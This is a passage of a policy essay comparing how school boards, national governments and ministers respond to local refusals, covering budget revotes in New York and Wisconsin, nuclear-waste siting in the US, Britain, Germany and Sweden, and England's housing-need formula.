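| Odessa-Montour | Nearly 13% | 6.2% | 57.0% yes, needed 60% | Won, 279 to 91 |
| South Country | 13.45% | 5.52% | 28.7% yes, needed 60% | Won |

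The figures for Rome and West Canada Valley come from WIBX's *Rome, West Canada Valley Adopt New School Budgets* (2026), and those for Odessa-Montour from Finger Lakes Daily News' *Revised School Budgets Pass in Prattsburgh, Odessa-Montour*. Newsday reported South Country's cuts.

Three of these boards cut their tax increases by between two fifths and nearly three fifths, which looks far more generous than anything in Oregon in 1971. The cuts were much smaller as a share of the whole budget. Rome's budget fell from about $166 million to a little over $165 million, and South Country cut nearly $6 million from $151 million, or 4 per cent. Most of a school budget pays for things the district can't easily drop, so a small cut in spending can greatly reduce the tax increase that voters notice.

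Some of these budgets were defeated even though a majority voted for them. Of the 14 districts that needed 60 per cent in May 2026, six got more than half the vote. In West Canada Valley, most voters had already said yes when the board asked again.

In May, 37.9 per cent of Randolph voters supported the school budget. The board made concessions, and the revised budget did better in June but still failed. The Post-Journal's *Randolph voters defeat budget in revote* (2026) reports that the district will now run on an austerity budget for 2026–27. New York's limit on revotes made the second defeat final, at least for that year, so the board could not try a third version in July.

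### When the second vote is the better measure

A first vote can easily misrepresent what the people affected want. In Germantown, only 178 people voted in May 2025, so few that a school concert on the same evening could decide the result. A budget that failed in Ogdensburg in May 2026 passed in June, when twice as many people voted. If more of the people affected take part in the second vote, it is arguably the better measure of what they want.

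The claim is weaker if most of the effort to turn out voters came from one side. Ogdensburg's teachers' union phoned voters, knocked on doors and sent mailers before the June vote. In Bayport-Blue Point, where the union canvassed for the first time since 1976, the yes vote rose from 54.5 to 69 per cent. The union was entitled to campaign, and its opponents could have done the same. But after a first defeat, a board's best-organised supporters know they need to turn up, while people who voted no may think the matter is settled.

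Doubts about a close result also apply when a budget passes. Rome's board lost by 24 votes in May and won by 39 in June, and the June result stood. If a 24-vote margin was too narrow to trust, a 39-vote margin was hardly better. A rule that treated both sides alike would let opponents ask for another vote after a narrow yes, just as the board can after a narrow no.

The strongest case for a second vote is that the board has changed its proposal. But the board learns little from a yes-or-no ballot about what to change, because people vote no for different reasons. WKBW's *Voters in five WNY school districts rejected proposed budgets* reports that Mark Warnes, a West Valley resident, said the budget was too high for a shrinking district and hoped the district would draw on its reserves of about $7 million. It also reports that Lyndonville voters rejected the budget by 172 to 129 but approved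 a new school bus by 170 to 129 and a library tax by 159 to 140, so the board there could see that they weren't against all spending. Similarly, if a council asked separate questions about a depot's site and its night-time buses, its planners would learn more from a no.

Concessions to one group can hurt another. South Country's second budget gave taxpayers a smaller increase by laying off nearly three dozen more staff, on top of 60 job cuts already planned, and by dropping junior varsity sports and some advanced courses. Most of the pupils who lost these sports and courses were too young to vote in either round.

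Boards also sometimes get new information between the two votes. New York's legislature often passes the state budget late, so a district may have to guess in May how much aid it will get. In 2025 the state gave Mahopac more than the district had expected, and the budget put to voters in June used more accurate figures. A second vote makes sense in such a case, even if voters haven't changed their views.

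### Retries in Wisconsin and proposed limits in Idaho

In Wisconsin, school districts hold referendums to raise taxes above a state limit or to borrow for buildings. The Wisconsin Policy Forum counts a question as a retry if the district had lost a vote for the same broad purpose (running costs or building) within the previous two years. Of the 94 questions on ballots in February and April 2025, 36 were retries. Seventeen of the retries (47 per cent) passed, compared with 36 of the other 58 questions (62 per cent). Questions that followed a recent defeat therefore passed less often, as they did in New York from one year to the next.

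Since 1990, 484 of the 634 requests that districts retried after a first defeat eventually passed, or 76 per cent. This count uses 634 rather than the Forum's figure of 684 because the Forum's own breakdown, 350 building questions and 284 on running costs, adds up to 634. That total also matches its statement that districts retried 58.6 per cent of the defeats.

That figure overstates the effect of repetition alone. Districts choose which defeats to retry, and they presumably prefer those they think they can reverse. A retry may also differ from the original proposal, and the Forum counts a building request as successful if the district splits it up and only one part passes. Arrowhead's district, for example, asked for $261.2 million in late 2024 and $136.2 million the following spring, and lost both times. More than half of all first defeats (597 of 1,081) never led to a yes.

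Districts retried fewer than half of the running-cost requests that failed between 2011 and 2013, but more than 80 per cent of those that failed between 2022 and 2024. Inflation has put pressure on their budgets, and the Forum thinks a 2018 state law may also have contributed. Under that law, a district that loses a vote on running costs can't benefit for three years from increases in the state's minimum revenue limit, unless it wins a later vote. A refusal therefore makes the district's fallback worse and gives the board another reason to ask again. In Mauston, the district told voters that it would have to dissolve if they refused, and they approved the money at the third attempt. Such a warning gives the setter the same advantage even if it is true, as this one may well have been.

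In 2020, Idaho legislators tried to limit repeat votes. One bill would have made school districts and other local governments wait 11 months after a bond issue (a request to borrow money) failed before putting it to voters again. Another would have confined school levy and bond votes to May and November. The state House passed the first bill 48 to 21 and the second 45 to 20, but neither got a hearing in the Senate that year, according to Idaho Education News.

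That summer the West Ada district, Idaho's largest, gave supporters of such limits a new example. Voters had just rejected a two-year levy worth $28 million, and the trustees voted to put the same levy on the August ballot. The first vote had shared a ballot with party primaries and drawn 37 per cent turnout, the highest for an Idaho primary in four decades. The district had little prospect of matching that in late August, so it couldn't easily argue that a second vote would be more representative. Its spokesman said instead that the pandemic had kept the district from explaining the levy at public meetings. The 11-month wait wouldn't have prevented the August vote, because it applied to bonds and not to levies, but the second bill would have, because it abolished August votes altogether.

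Waiting periods help voters more when the consequences of a no vote are tolerable. West Ada had $27 million in savings and could have covered most of the missing money from them, so a long wait would have inconvenienced the district but not closed its schools. In an Oregon district with no tax base in 1971, an 11-month wait would have helped the board, because voters would have had to accept the first proposal or see the schools close. Without that wait, they could reject a budget in the hope of a smaller one a few weeks later, though boards seldom offered much of a reduction.

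## Radioactive-waste sites: local refusals in the United States, Britain and Germany

A government that wants to bury nuclear waste can respond to a local refusal by improving the terms, looking elsewhere or overruling it. Unlike a school board, it can't come back with a slightly smaller proposal. Until it finds a site, spent fuel stays in surface stores, mostly at power stations, so a refusal leaves the waste with the people who live near those stores.

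In the United States, Congress can overrule a state that refuses a radioactive-waste site. In Britain, a community can withdraw from the search for a site. In Germany, a region can have a proposal re-examined, but parliament decides.

### The 1986 analysis of five sites

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the president for characterisation, in which engineers would sink shafts to the depth of the future repository and test the rock. The choice of one site to build on would come later. The department's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) explains how it chose the three.

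The Department of Energy began in February 1983 with nine possible sites in six states and later nominated five. In draft reports of December 1984, it compared the five using three simple methods of combining rankings. After numerous comments on these methods, it applied one of them more rigorously and published the result, a multiattribute utility analysis, in a separate report (Department of Energy, 1986). This type of analysis is a more careful version of the weighted scoring in the depot example, based on stated trade-offs such as how much money it is worth spending to avoid one death.

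The analysis treated the time after the repository closes separately from the time before. For the first 10,000 years after closure, it compared releases of radioactive material with the Environmental Protection Agency's limit. Releases at one hundredth of the limit earned a utility of 99.00, and releases at one ten-thousandth earned 99.99. Both figures fit a simple formula:

Utility = 100 × (1 − r)

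where r is the releases as a share of the limit. The estimates ran from 0.0001 of the limit at the best site to 0.002 at the worst, so a twentyfold difference in leakage became a difference of about 0.2 points out of 100. Once the department had added the period up to 100,000 years and the chance of unlikely events, all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99.

If the estimates were right, the department had good reason to treat the sites as equally safe in the long run. But under the formula, doubts about leakage could hardly affect the ranking. To lower a site's utility to 90, an objector would have had to show that releases would be 50 to 1,000 times the department's estimate.

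So only the effects before closure distinguished the sites. The analysis used eight measures of health and safety, three of environmental damage, one of social and economic disruption, and two of cost.

| Site and rock | Health and safety | Environment and society | Cost | All 14 measures | Without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada (tuff) | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi (salt) | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |
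| Deaf Smith County, Texas (salt) | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Davis Canyon, Utah (salt) | 3rd | 5th | 4th | 4th | 5th |
| Hanford, Washington (basalt) | 5th | 1st | 5th | 5th | 1st |

The final ranking, which combined the periods before and after closure, matched the order in the column for all 14 measures. Yucca Mountain was the top recommendation, and Hanford came last.

### Why the department chose the site in last place

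The department recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, choosing the fifth-ranked site over the second. It gave two main reasons. First, cost dominated the ranking, although the department's own guidelines put cost among the least important considerations and the estimates were still very rough. Second, studying different kinds of rock would protect the programme if one kind proved unsuitable. Two of the three top-ranked sites were in salt and none was in basalt.

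The department's three sites are the top three when cost is left out. That ranking matches the one for environment and society rather than the one for health and safety, and Hanford comes first in it despite coming last on health and safety. The department played this down by pointing out that Hanford's extra transport risks were mostly away from the site and mainly non-radiological, but those risks still matter to people along the route.

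The case for varied rock is stronger, since a shortlist of three can have a strength that no single site has. Hanford was the only basalt site, so any shortlist with three kinds of rock had to include it. The need for variety doesn't explain why the department chose Deaf Smith as the salt site over Richton, which ranked higher. The department said Deaf Smith stayed in the top three under most combinations of measures, while Richton moved between first and fourth.

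This is a reasonable argument, but an official who can choose among many combinations can find one that favours a site chosen for other reasons. The department did publish both the ranking and its departure from it, so outsiders could check the argument. A National Academy of Sciences board that reviewed the method thought its main use was "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision", not to make the decision.

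Energy Secretary John Herrington announced the three sites on 28 May 1986. The same day he dropped the search for a second repository, also planned under the 1982 Act. The trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange warned in the headline of its report *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) that this endangered the whole programme.

### Congress leaves only Nevada

In 1987, before the department had characterised any of the three sites, Congress amended the Act to consider only Yucca Mountain. Congress cited high costs, according to *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy*. The department expected characterisation to cost more than $500 million per site, and Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) estimated up to $1 billion in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*. Dropping two sites would have saved about $2 billion at the higher figure.

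Congress chose the site that ranked first in the 1986 analysis, but the analysis can't justify that choice. The department had designed the method to help choose three sites for study, and had said that cost might properly count for more in a later choice among three fully studied sites. Congress made the final choice without full studies of three sites.

The amendments also changed the effect of a state's refusal. Under the 1982 Act, if a state's disapproval stood, the president had to recommend another site within a year. The environmental impact statement had to consider at least three candidate sites, and later site choices had to take account of the need to spread repositories among regions. Congress deleted all three requirements, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Nevada could still disapprove, but if its disapproval stood, the country would have no site and the law would not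 require anyone to propose another. This gave members of Congress from other states a stronger reason to overrule Nevada, and those from Texas and Washington no longer had to worry that their state was next.

### How Congress overrode Nevada in 2002

Under the Act, once the president recommends a site, the host state has 60 days to send Congress a notice of disapproval. This blocks the site unless Congress passes a resolution approving it within 90 days of continuous session and the resolution becomes law.

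President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain on 15 February 2002. Governor Kenny Guinn sent Nevada's disapproval on 8 April. He called the project "the product of extremely bad science, extremely bad law, and extremely bad public policy" (American Institute of Physics, 2002). The House voted 306 to 117 to override him on 8 May (League of Conservation Voters, *Yucca Mountain*, 2002). The Senate vote on 9 July was 60 to 39 (American Institute of Physics, *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed*, 2002). The resolution became law on 23 July (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–200*, 2002).

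Nevada came closer to winning than the votes suggest. The Senate majority leader, Tom Daschle, opposed the project and normally controlled what came to a vote. According to *Yucca Mountain Approved by Congress*, he and Nevada's two senators hoped to let the 90 days run out. But the Act let any senator move to take up the resolution, and it allowed no debate on that motion. It also limited debate on the resolution to ten hours and barred amendments. A Republican senator used this procedure to force a vote.

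The state's refusal stands if Congress does not act, but the procedure removes the usual ways of keeping Congress from acting. To block the resolution overriding its refusal, Nevada needed a majority in at least one chamber, and it had two of the 100 senators. The president could have vetoed the resolution, but he had recommended the site himself.

### Yucca Mountain after the override

The override let the Department of Energy apply for a licence, which it did in 2008. Two years later, under President Obama, the department tried to withdraw the application. The next administration requested money to resume licensing for budget years 2018 to 2020, but Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The proceeding is still suspended, and regulators have never authorised construction, as Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear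 Waste Impasse* reports. Only a five-mile exploratory tunnel exists underground. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that the government has spent more than $15 billion on the project.

Delay has cost even more. The government had contracted to start taking spent fuel from power companies in 1998 and has been in breach ever since. By late 2024 it had paid the companies $11.1 billion and expected to pay another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, according to Radwaste Solutions' *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* (2024), for a total of roughly $49 billion to $56 billion. In 2014 the department also stopped collecting the fee meant to pay for disposal, after courts ordered it to stop because it no longer had a disposal programme (Center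 on Global Energy Policy, 2026). The override didn't cause all of this, since the 1998 deadline had passed four years before Nevada formally refused, but the bill kept growing after it.

Yucca Mountain shows that overriding a refusal doesn't necessarily end the dispute. Congress settled one legal question in 2002, but the project still needed a licence, yearly funding and support from successive presidents, and Nevada could fight it at each stage. A project that takes decades to build gives opponents many more of these chances than a bus depot would. One case can't show that overrides always fail, and Nevada had unusual help because one of its senators, Harry Reid, had become majority leader by the time the department tried to withdraw the licence application. A state with less influence might have lost for good.

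In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could make fuel, reprocess it and dispose of it. *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. On 28 July the department named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts and suggested that a campus could bring up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. Utah and Louisiana had been on the 1983 list of nine sites, which the government chose without asking for volunteers.

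These are early expressions of interest. The agreements commit neither side, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) points out, and a state may want a fuel factory or a data centre more than a repository. A governor's offer also doesn't show that local people agree. In West Virginia, state officials proposed an old quarry near Harpers Ferry, and residents and local officials found out only after the state had applied. Governor Patrick Morrisey withdrew the state after they objected.

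Yucca Mountain remains the only candidate site authorised by law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* reports that the department told a Nevada newspaper in August 2026 that Congress would probably need to change the clause naming the site. That month Nevada's senators introduced a bill to repeal the clause, after similar bills in 2018, 2019 and 2024. They have also proposed a bill requiring the consent of states, local governments and tribes for any repository, but it stalled in committee, so a state that volunteers has no general legal right to refuse later.

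### Britain in 2013: two yeses and a no

A British government white paper of 2008 invited communities to discuss hosting a repository and let them withdraw later. The main response came from west Cumbria, home of the Sellafield nuclear complex, where Copeland and Allerdale borough councils joined the talks along with Cumbria County Council.

On 30 January 2013, the ruling committees of the three councils voted on whether to begin desk studies of possible sites. Copeland voted in favour by 6 to 1 and Allerdale by 5 to 2, but the county voted against by 7 to 3. The government had agreed to continue the search only if both the boroughs and the county consented, so the county's vote ended the search.

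The boroughs and the county each had a reasonable claim to speak for the people affected. The boroughs contained the land under discussion and the homes of many Sellafield workers. The county was responsible for roads and for a wider area that depended on tourism in the Lake District. Its leaders also worried that the right to withdraw was a government promise with no basis in statute, and that ministers might have changed the policy by the time a borough wanted to withdraw.

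### Which councils count under the later policy

The government's 2018 policy for England, *Working with Communities*, changed who could stop a search. Anyone with an idea for a site can now start a discussion. If the discussion goes further, the developer, Nuclear Waste Services, sets up a community partnership for a search area made up of council wards. At least one principal local authority (a district, county or unitary council) has to take part, so where there are two tiers of council, one may stay out.

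Under this rule, Copeland and Allerdale could have carried on without the county after the 2013 votes. The county's refusal would have meant only that it had no seat in the partnership.

The policy also narrows the community as the search advances. The "potential host community" consists of the wards that would contain the surface buildings, the tunnel access and the new transport links, plus any others that would be physically affected directly. Only its residents take part in the final test of public support. This favours people who would live beside the works over people a few miles away who might lose tourist income. Whoever draws the boundary can therefore affect the result, much as the town could by asking only North's residents about the depot.

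In April 2023, as part of a general reorganisation of local government, the government abolished Cumbria's county and borough councils and placed the former areas of Copeland and Allerdale under a new unitary authority, Cumberland. As a result, those areas no longer have separate borough and county councils that could disagree.

### The right of withdrawal and the final test

A community can leave the search at any time before the test of public support. The principal councils in the partnership decide whether to leave, and they don't have to ask residents first. Partnerships can spend up to £1 million a year on local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling begins. A community that leaves doesn't have to pay the money back.

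The test comes before the developer applies for permission to build. It may be a local referendum, a formal consultation or a representative opinion poll. A negative result ends the search there. If the result is positive, the developer still needs planning consent and permits from regulators.

To go ahead, at least one council must continue to support the project and residents must agree, while the councils can end the search alone. Together the two steps come close to a strict veto, since the policy gives ministers no power to overrule a community. Unlike Nevada's right to disapprove, however, they rest on policy rather than legislation, so the concern Cumbria raised in 2013 still applies.

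Councils in Lincolnshire used the withdrawal rule in 2025. Their partnership had begun in 2022 with a disused gas terminal on the coast at Theddlethorpe as the likely surface site. In January 2025 Nuclear Waste Services shifted its focus to farmland several miles inland. This was not the proposal the councils had joined to discuss, and opposition grew. East Lindsey District Council withdrew that spring, but the search continued because the county council remained in the partnership. The search ended when the county council withdrew in June.

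The two councils had earlier talked of putting the question to a public vote by 2027, but they withdrew before holding one. Opponents of the site had little reason to mind, while residents who wanted the jobs could not appeal against the councils' decision.

Five areas have entered the search under the 2018 policy. In Allerdale, the developer stopped in 2023 because it found too little suitable rock. In South Holderness, East Riding of Yorkshire Council withdrew in February 2024, weeks after the talks became public. Lincolnshire also left the search, so only Mid Copeland and South Copeland remained, both close to Sellafield. The search is now back in the area where the boroughs said yes in 2013, and twelve years later no site has been chosen.

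### Germany's one request per proposal

Germany's Site Selection Act, which parliament substantially revised in 2017, lets regions challenge the reasoning behind the choice of a site but gives them no right to refuse it. The Act aims to find the site in Germany with the best possible safety for a million years, and a veto would conflict with that aim because it could rule out the safest region.

A state-owned company, the Bundesgesellschaft für Endlagerung (BGE), runs the search. It first proposes regions to explore from the surface, then sites to explore underground, and finally one site for the repository. Each region it proposes for surface exploration gets a regional conference open to residents aged 16 or over. A smaller committee, drawn equally from local authorities, social groups and individual citizens, does much of the conference's work.

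If a regional conference finds a defect in a proposal, it can file a re-examination request (*Nachprüfauftrag*). It may file one for each of the three proposals, within six months at most. The request must name the defect, and BGE must recheck that part of its work before the procedure continues. A conference could argue, for instance, that BGE had relied on too few boreholes or had misapplied one of the Act's geological criteria, but local opposition alone does not count as a defect.

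BGE can answer such a request by defending its original proposal, so the rule may lead it to resubmit the same plan with better reasons. The request would still have some use, because BGE would have to put those reasons on record, where the regulator, parliament and the courts could read them. A conference could change the outcome by finding a serious error, but not by objecting to the aims of the Act.

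The federal regulator formally rules on whether the search has followed the Act before parliament decides which sites BGE may explore underground, and again before parliament decides on the final site. Local authorities, residents and landowners in the affected area can challenge each ruling at the Federal Administrative Court, which hears the case as the first and last instance. The Act provides no such ruling before parliament's first decision, which selects regions for surface exploration, so a region cannot bring this kind of case until the second stage.

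Germany's parliament takes all three decisions by passing a law. This makes elected politicians responsible for choosing a region that may not want the waste. It also means that a local majority can lose to a national one, as Nevada did. However, Germany allows for a re-examination and a court ruling before the vote, whereas Congress voted on Yucca Mountain before any regulator had reviewed a licence application.

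No regional conference has been able to request a re-examination yet, because BGE doesn't plan to propose regions until late 2027. The search was already at least 15 years behind schedule before any region could object. The Act set 2031 as the target year for choosing a site, but BGE said in 2022 that 2046 was the earliest realistic date, and a 2024 study for the regulator suggested 2074. Three requests from each region would add little to this delay. Because the conferences act in parallel, filing would take 18 months if each conference used the full six months every time, although the re-examinations themselves would take longer.

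### Sweden's municipal veto

Sweden let municipalities refuse, and it is now building a repository. In 1992 SKB, the waste firm of Sweden's nuclear companies, wrote to all Swedish municipalities to find any willing to consider one. After early studies, two northern municipalities voted no in referendums, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and SKB left both. It then concentrated on municipalities that already had nuclear plants or were near them, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

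Under Sweden's Environmental Code, the government normally needs the municipal council's approval to permit a radioactive-waste facility. Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favour in October 2020. The government approved the facility in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

The council does not have a strict veto, because the Code lets the government overrule it if the facility is exceptionally important to the nation and no suitable site exists where the local council would agree. The government didn't need this exception at Forsmark. The exception may still have influenced the municipalities, but SKB's departure from Storuman and Malå gave others reason to believe that a refusal would be respected.

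| Country and rule | What a local refusal can do | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | Stop the site unless Congress overrides it | 24 years since the override | No licence, tens of billions of dollars in damages |
| Britain, 2008 | End the search if the boroughs or the county refuse | Under 5 years | Search ended |
| Britain, 2018 | End the search once the last principal council leaves or the final test fails | Over 6 years to Lincolnshire's exit | Two areas left |
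| Germany, 2017 | Force one re-examination of each proposal | 9 years so far | No regions proposed yet |
| Sweden | Block a permit, except in special circumstances | 30 years from first letter to permit | Under construction |

The costs are hard to compare. American courts have awarded damages for the government's broken contracts, but Britain and Germany have no equivalent figure. The American damages depend as much on the government's promise to start taking the waste by 1998 as on the override.

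Sweden's experience shows that siting is possible even with a right to refuse, but it doesn't prove that the right will work everywhere. Forsmark already had a nuclear power station, so its residents knew the industry and many depended on it for work. The same is true of the two areas left in the British search. SKB could also accept any site that was safe enough, whereas Germany's law requires the safest one, which may be in a region that has no nuclear industry and doesn't want one.

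## England's housing-need formula: a rejected formula replaced and restored

Each planning authority in England, usually the local council, should have a local plan for how many homes the area will get and where they can go. A national formula, the standard method, gives the authority a starting figure for homes per year. Residents often oppose new housing, as they do waste sites, but a government can spread homes over the whole country. When Conservative MPs and councils rejected a new version of the formula in 2020, ministers shifted planned homes from one kind of area to another and kept their national target.

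### From 100,000 homes to a yearly number

The official guidance, *Housing and economic needs assessment*, sets out the current formula in two steps. The council takes 0.8 per cent of the existing homes in its area as a baseline. It then raises that figure if houses are expensive compared with local pay. The affordability ratio used for this is the median house price divided by the median earnings of people who work in the area, averaged over five years.

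Adjustment = 1 + 0.95 × (ratio − 5) / 5

Homes needed per year = 0.008 × existing homes × adjustment

If the ratio is 5 or less, the baseline stays as it is. An area with 100,000 homes has a baseline of 800 homes a year. If its ratio is 9, the formula multiplies the baseline by 1.76, for a need of 1,408 homes a year.

| Affordability ratio | Adjustment | Homes a year for an area with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
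| 5 or less | 1.00 | 800 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 1,104 |
| 9 | 1.76 | 1,408 |
| 12 | 2.33 | 1,864 |

The 0.8 per cent and the 0.95 function like the weights in the bus-depot example, and a council can't change them. If the council in the third row proved that officials had counted 1,000 too many homes, its housing-need figure would fall by only 14, but if ministers lowered the 0.95 to 0.25, the figure would fall to 960.

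The guidance calls the result a housing need, which doesn't take into account whether there is room for the homes. The council then sets a housing requirement, the number its plan will aim for, which may be lower than the need if the council can show a shortage of land or other constraints. It can't justify a lower number by arguing that its residents don't want the homes.

### How the formula changed between 2020 and 2024

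The earlier formula started from projected growth in the number of households. It raised that figure where house prices were more than four times earnings and capped the increase at 40 per cent, as Designing Buildings' *Standard method of calculating local housing need* explains. An early version of the guidance, *How is a minimum annual local housing need figure calculated*, told councils to use the most recent projections. When new projections came out lower, the government told councils to go back to the 2014 ones, and the *Housing and economic needs assessment* of December 2020 still required them. Ministers chose the inputs because they wanted about 300,000 homes a year.

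In August 2020 Boris Johnson's government proposed a new formula. The baseline would be the projected growth in households or 0.5 per cent of existing homes, whichever was higher. The price adjustment would also count how much the affordability ratio had worsened over ten years, and the government would remove the cap. The biggest increases were in London and in expensive suburbs and rural districts in the south, while the formula gave several northern cities figures lower than the number of homes they had recently been building.

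The next table shows why, using two invented areas, a suburb and a city, each with 100,000 homes and projected growth of 600 households a year. The suburb's affordability ratio has risen from 9 to 12 in ten years. The city is one of the 20 largest, and its ratio has stayed at 5. Only the formula changes from row to row.

| Formula | Status | National total per year | Expensive suburb | Cheaper city |
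|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2020 | Expected of councils | About 270,000 | 840 | 638 |
| August 2020 proposal | Never adopted | 337,000 | 1,350 | 638 |
| December 2020 | Expected of councils | Just under 300,000 | 840 | 861 |
| December 2023 | Advisory | About 300,000 | 840 | 861 |
| December 2024 | Mandatory | About 370,000 | 1,864 | 800 |

Many of the suburbs and rural districts with the largest increases had Conservative councils and MPs. In a Commons debate in October 2020, backbenchers including the former prime minister Theresa May attacked the proposal. Critics called it a "mutant algorithm", a phrase Johnson had used that summer about the formula for exam grades. The government had a large majority, but it planned a wider reform of planning law that would be hard to pass if its own MPs opposed it.

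In December 2020 the government dropped the proposal, went back to the old formula and added 35 per cent to the numbers for the 20 largest cities and towns. The suburb in the table returned to exactly 840, and the city took on 223 more homes a year. The revolt mainly changed where the homes would go, since the national total fell only from 337,000 to about the 300,000 that ministers had wanted from the start.

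The second revolt, in late 2022, went further. Dozens of Conservative MPs backed a planning-bill amendment that would have ended mandatory targets, and the government postponed the vote and then gave way. The national planning rules of December 2023 described the formula's result as "an advisory starting-point". The formula stayed the same, but councils now had more room to plan for fewer homes.

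Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising to restore mandatory targets, and brought in the current formula that December. Rapleys' *NPPF Policy Comparison* (2026) puts the national total at 370,000 homes, up from 300,000, and reports that the total did not change when the government rewrote the planning rules in August 2026. The new total is higher than the one MPs rejected in 2020. The formula also dropped the extra 35 per cent for big cities. London's number fell from about 99,000 to about 88,000, so the rest of England had to plan for over a third more homes.

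Each extra point on the affordability ratio used to add 6.25 per cent to the baseline and now adds 19 per cent, so the new price adjustment is about three times as strong as the old one. The newsletter The Ground Level (2026) calls it nearly four times as aggressive because 0.95 replaced 0.25, but the two formulas also divide by different numbers. The new formula gives the suburb in the table 514 more homes a year than the rejected proposal, which its MP might have helped to defeat.

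A different party brought the higher numbers back after winning an election on them, so this wasn't a simple resubmission. But voters who disliked the total had little choice. Parallel Parliament's *Housing Development* (2025) records a minister reminding the Conservatives that their manifesto had promised 1.6 million homes, compared with Labour's 1.5 million.

### The case for a binding number

In *Building the homes we need*, UK ministers argue that local plans should settle "how to meet those needs, not whether to do so at all". Their argument depends on who has a say in a local refusal. The affordability adjustment exists partly for people who would like to live in an area, perhaps to be near their work, but can't afford to and so vote elsewhere. In *Full steam ahead to fast-track more homes near stations*, a press release from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government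 (MHCLG), housing secretary Angela Rayner described them as people "priced out of the communities where they want to live and work".

Without a binding number, each council also has a reason to let its neighbours build the homes. New homes may make housing cheaper across a whole region, but the district that builds them gets the traffic and loses the fields. If ten neighbouring councils all reason this way, none builds much, even if most people in all ten districts want cheaper housing. After the government promised in December 2022 to make the number advisory, dozens of councils delayed or withdrew their draft plans. That supports the case for a binding number, although some councils may only have been waiting to see the new rules.

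This is a good argument for having some binding number, but it doesn't show that the formula produces the right one. The affordability ratio uses the pay of people who work in an area, so a commuter suburb whose residents earn London salaries can look less affordable than it is to them. A seaside district with low-paid tourist jobs and wealthy retired incomers will also have a high ratio, and the incomers may buy the new homes too. The national total comes from a political target. MHCLG's *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system* (2026) describes the method as "aligned to our more ambitious national housing target".

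Building is still behind the target. In an August 2026 press release, the ministry said the government was passing the "quarter-way mark" towards 1.5 million homes, about 40 per cent of the way through a five-year parliament. Sites take years to plan and build, so it is too early to judge the 2024 formula.

### What happens if a council resists

A council that wants a housing requirement below the formula's figure has to persuade an inspector from the Planning Inspectorate, the government agency that examines every local plan. The inspector may accept the lower requirement if the council has good evidence about land or constraints. A council can't adopt a plan that the inspector finds unsound.

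Refusing to produce a plan is riskier. The new National Planning Policy Framework of August 2026, attached to South Woodham Ferrers Town Council's *Planning & Environment Committee Agenda* (2026), gives councils 30 months to prepare and adopt one. It also includes a reminder that the housing secretary can intervene if they make too little progress. A parish may write its own neighbourhood plan, but that plan should not lead to less development than the council's plan.

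Even so, councils have sometimes benefited from delay. MHCLG's *National Planning Policy Framework* (2026) lists revisions in September 2023, December 2023, December 2024 and August 2026. With four revisions in three years, councils had reason to hope that the next one would suit them better.

The new rules also move the argument about how to distribute homes above the district level. Groups of councils or elected mayors will write spatial development strategies, which cover at least 25 years and divide the homes among the districts. Under the official guidance, the need for the whole area should be at least the sum of the districts' needs. If one district needs 1,408 homes a year and its neighbour 800, the strategy can split the 2,208 differently but shouldn't reduce it. Councils should not then reopen the figure in their own plans. Mondaq's *The New NPPF* advises developers to take part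 at this stage because they may have few chances later. The same advice applies to residents, who are less likely to have heard of these strategies.

Each council must show that it has enough sites for five years of building, and the main penalty for falling short is losing control over where homes go. Mondaq's *The New National Planning Policy Framework (NPPF)* explains that once the requirement in a plan is more than five years old, the calculation uses the formula's number instead. If a plan requires 700 homes a year and the formula gives 1,408, the council needs sites for 3,500 homes until the plan's requirement is more than five years old, and for 7,040 after that.

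A second check, the Housing Delivery Test, compares the homes built in an area over three years with the number required. Irwin Mitchell's *Better late than never* (2026) lists the consequences of falling short.

| Homes delivered, as a share of those required | Consequence for the council |
|---|---|
| Below 95% | It must write an action plan |
| Below 85% | It must also find 20% more land for its five-year supply |
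| Below 75% | A presumption in favour of development also applies |

With the 20 per cent addition, the council in the example would need sites for 8,448 homes. Builders decide how fast to build, so a council could approve every application it receives and still be penalised for failing the test.

Until August 2026, a shortage of sites or a poor test result triggered the presumption, known as the "tilted balance", across a council's whole area. The new rules treat land inside towns and villages differently from land outside them. According to Planning Portal's *Government publishes latest NPPF with new strategic sites policy* (2026), the presumption now applies inside towns and villages whether or not the council has met its housing numbers. Development there should get permission unless its adverse effects substantially outweigh its benefits.

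Councils still refuse development outside settlements by default, with a list of exceptions. One exception is for homes that meet a proven unmet need, and Urbanist Architecture's *NPPF 2026* notes that a shortage of sites or a test result below 75 per cent can help prove that need. The developer must still satisfy rules on location and infrastructure. A council that meets its housing numbers can therefore protect its countryside better than one that doesn't, but it gains less from meeting them inside its towns than it did before.

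A bad fallback outcome gave power to whoever wrote the proposal in the school-budget votes, and here it gives power to central government and developers. A council can refuse to choose sites for 1,408 homes a year, but builders may then choose the sites themselves and apply for permission for each one separately.

### Who can appeal

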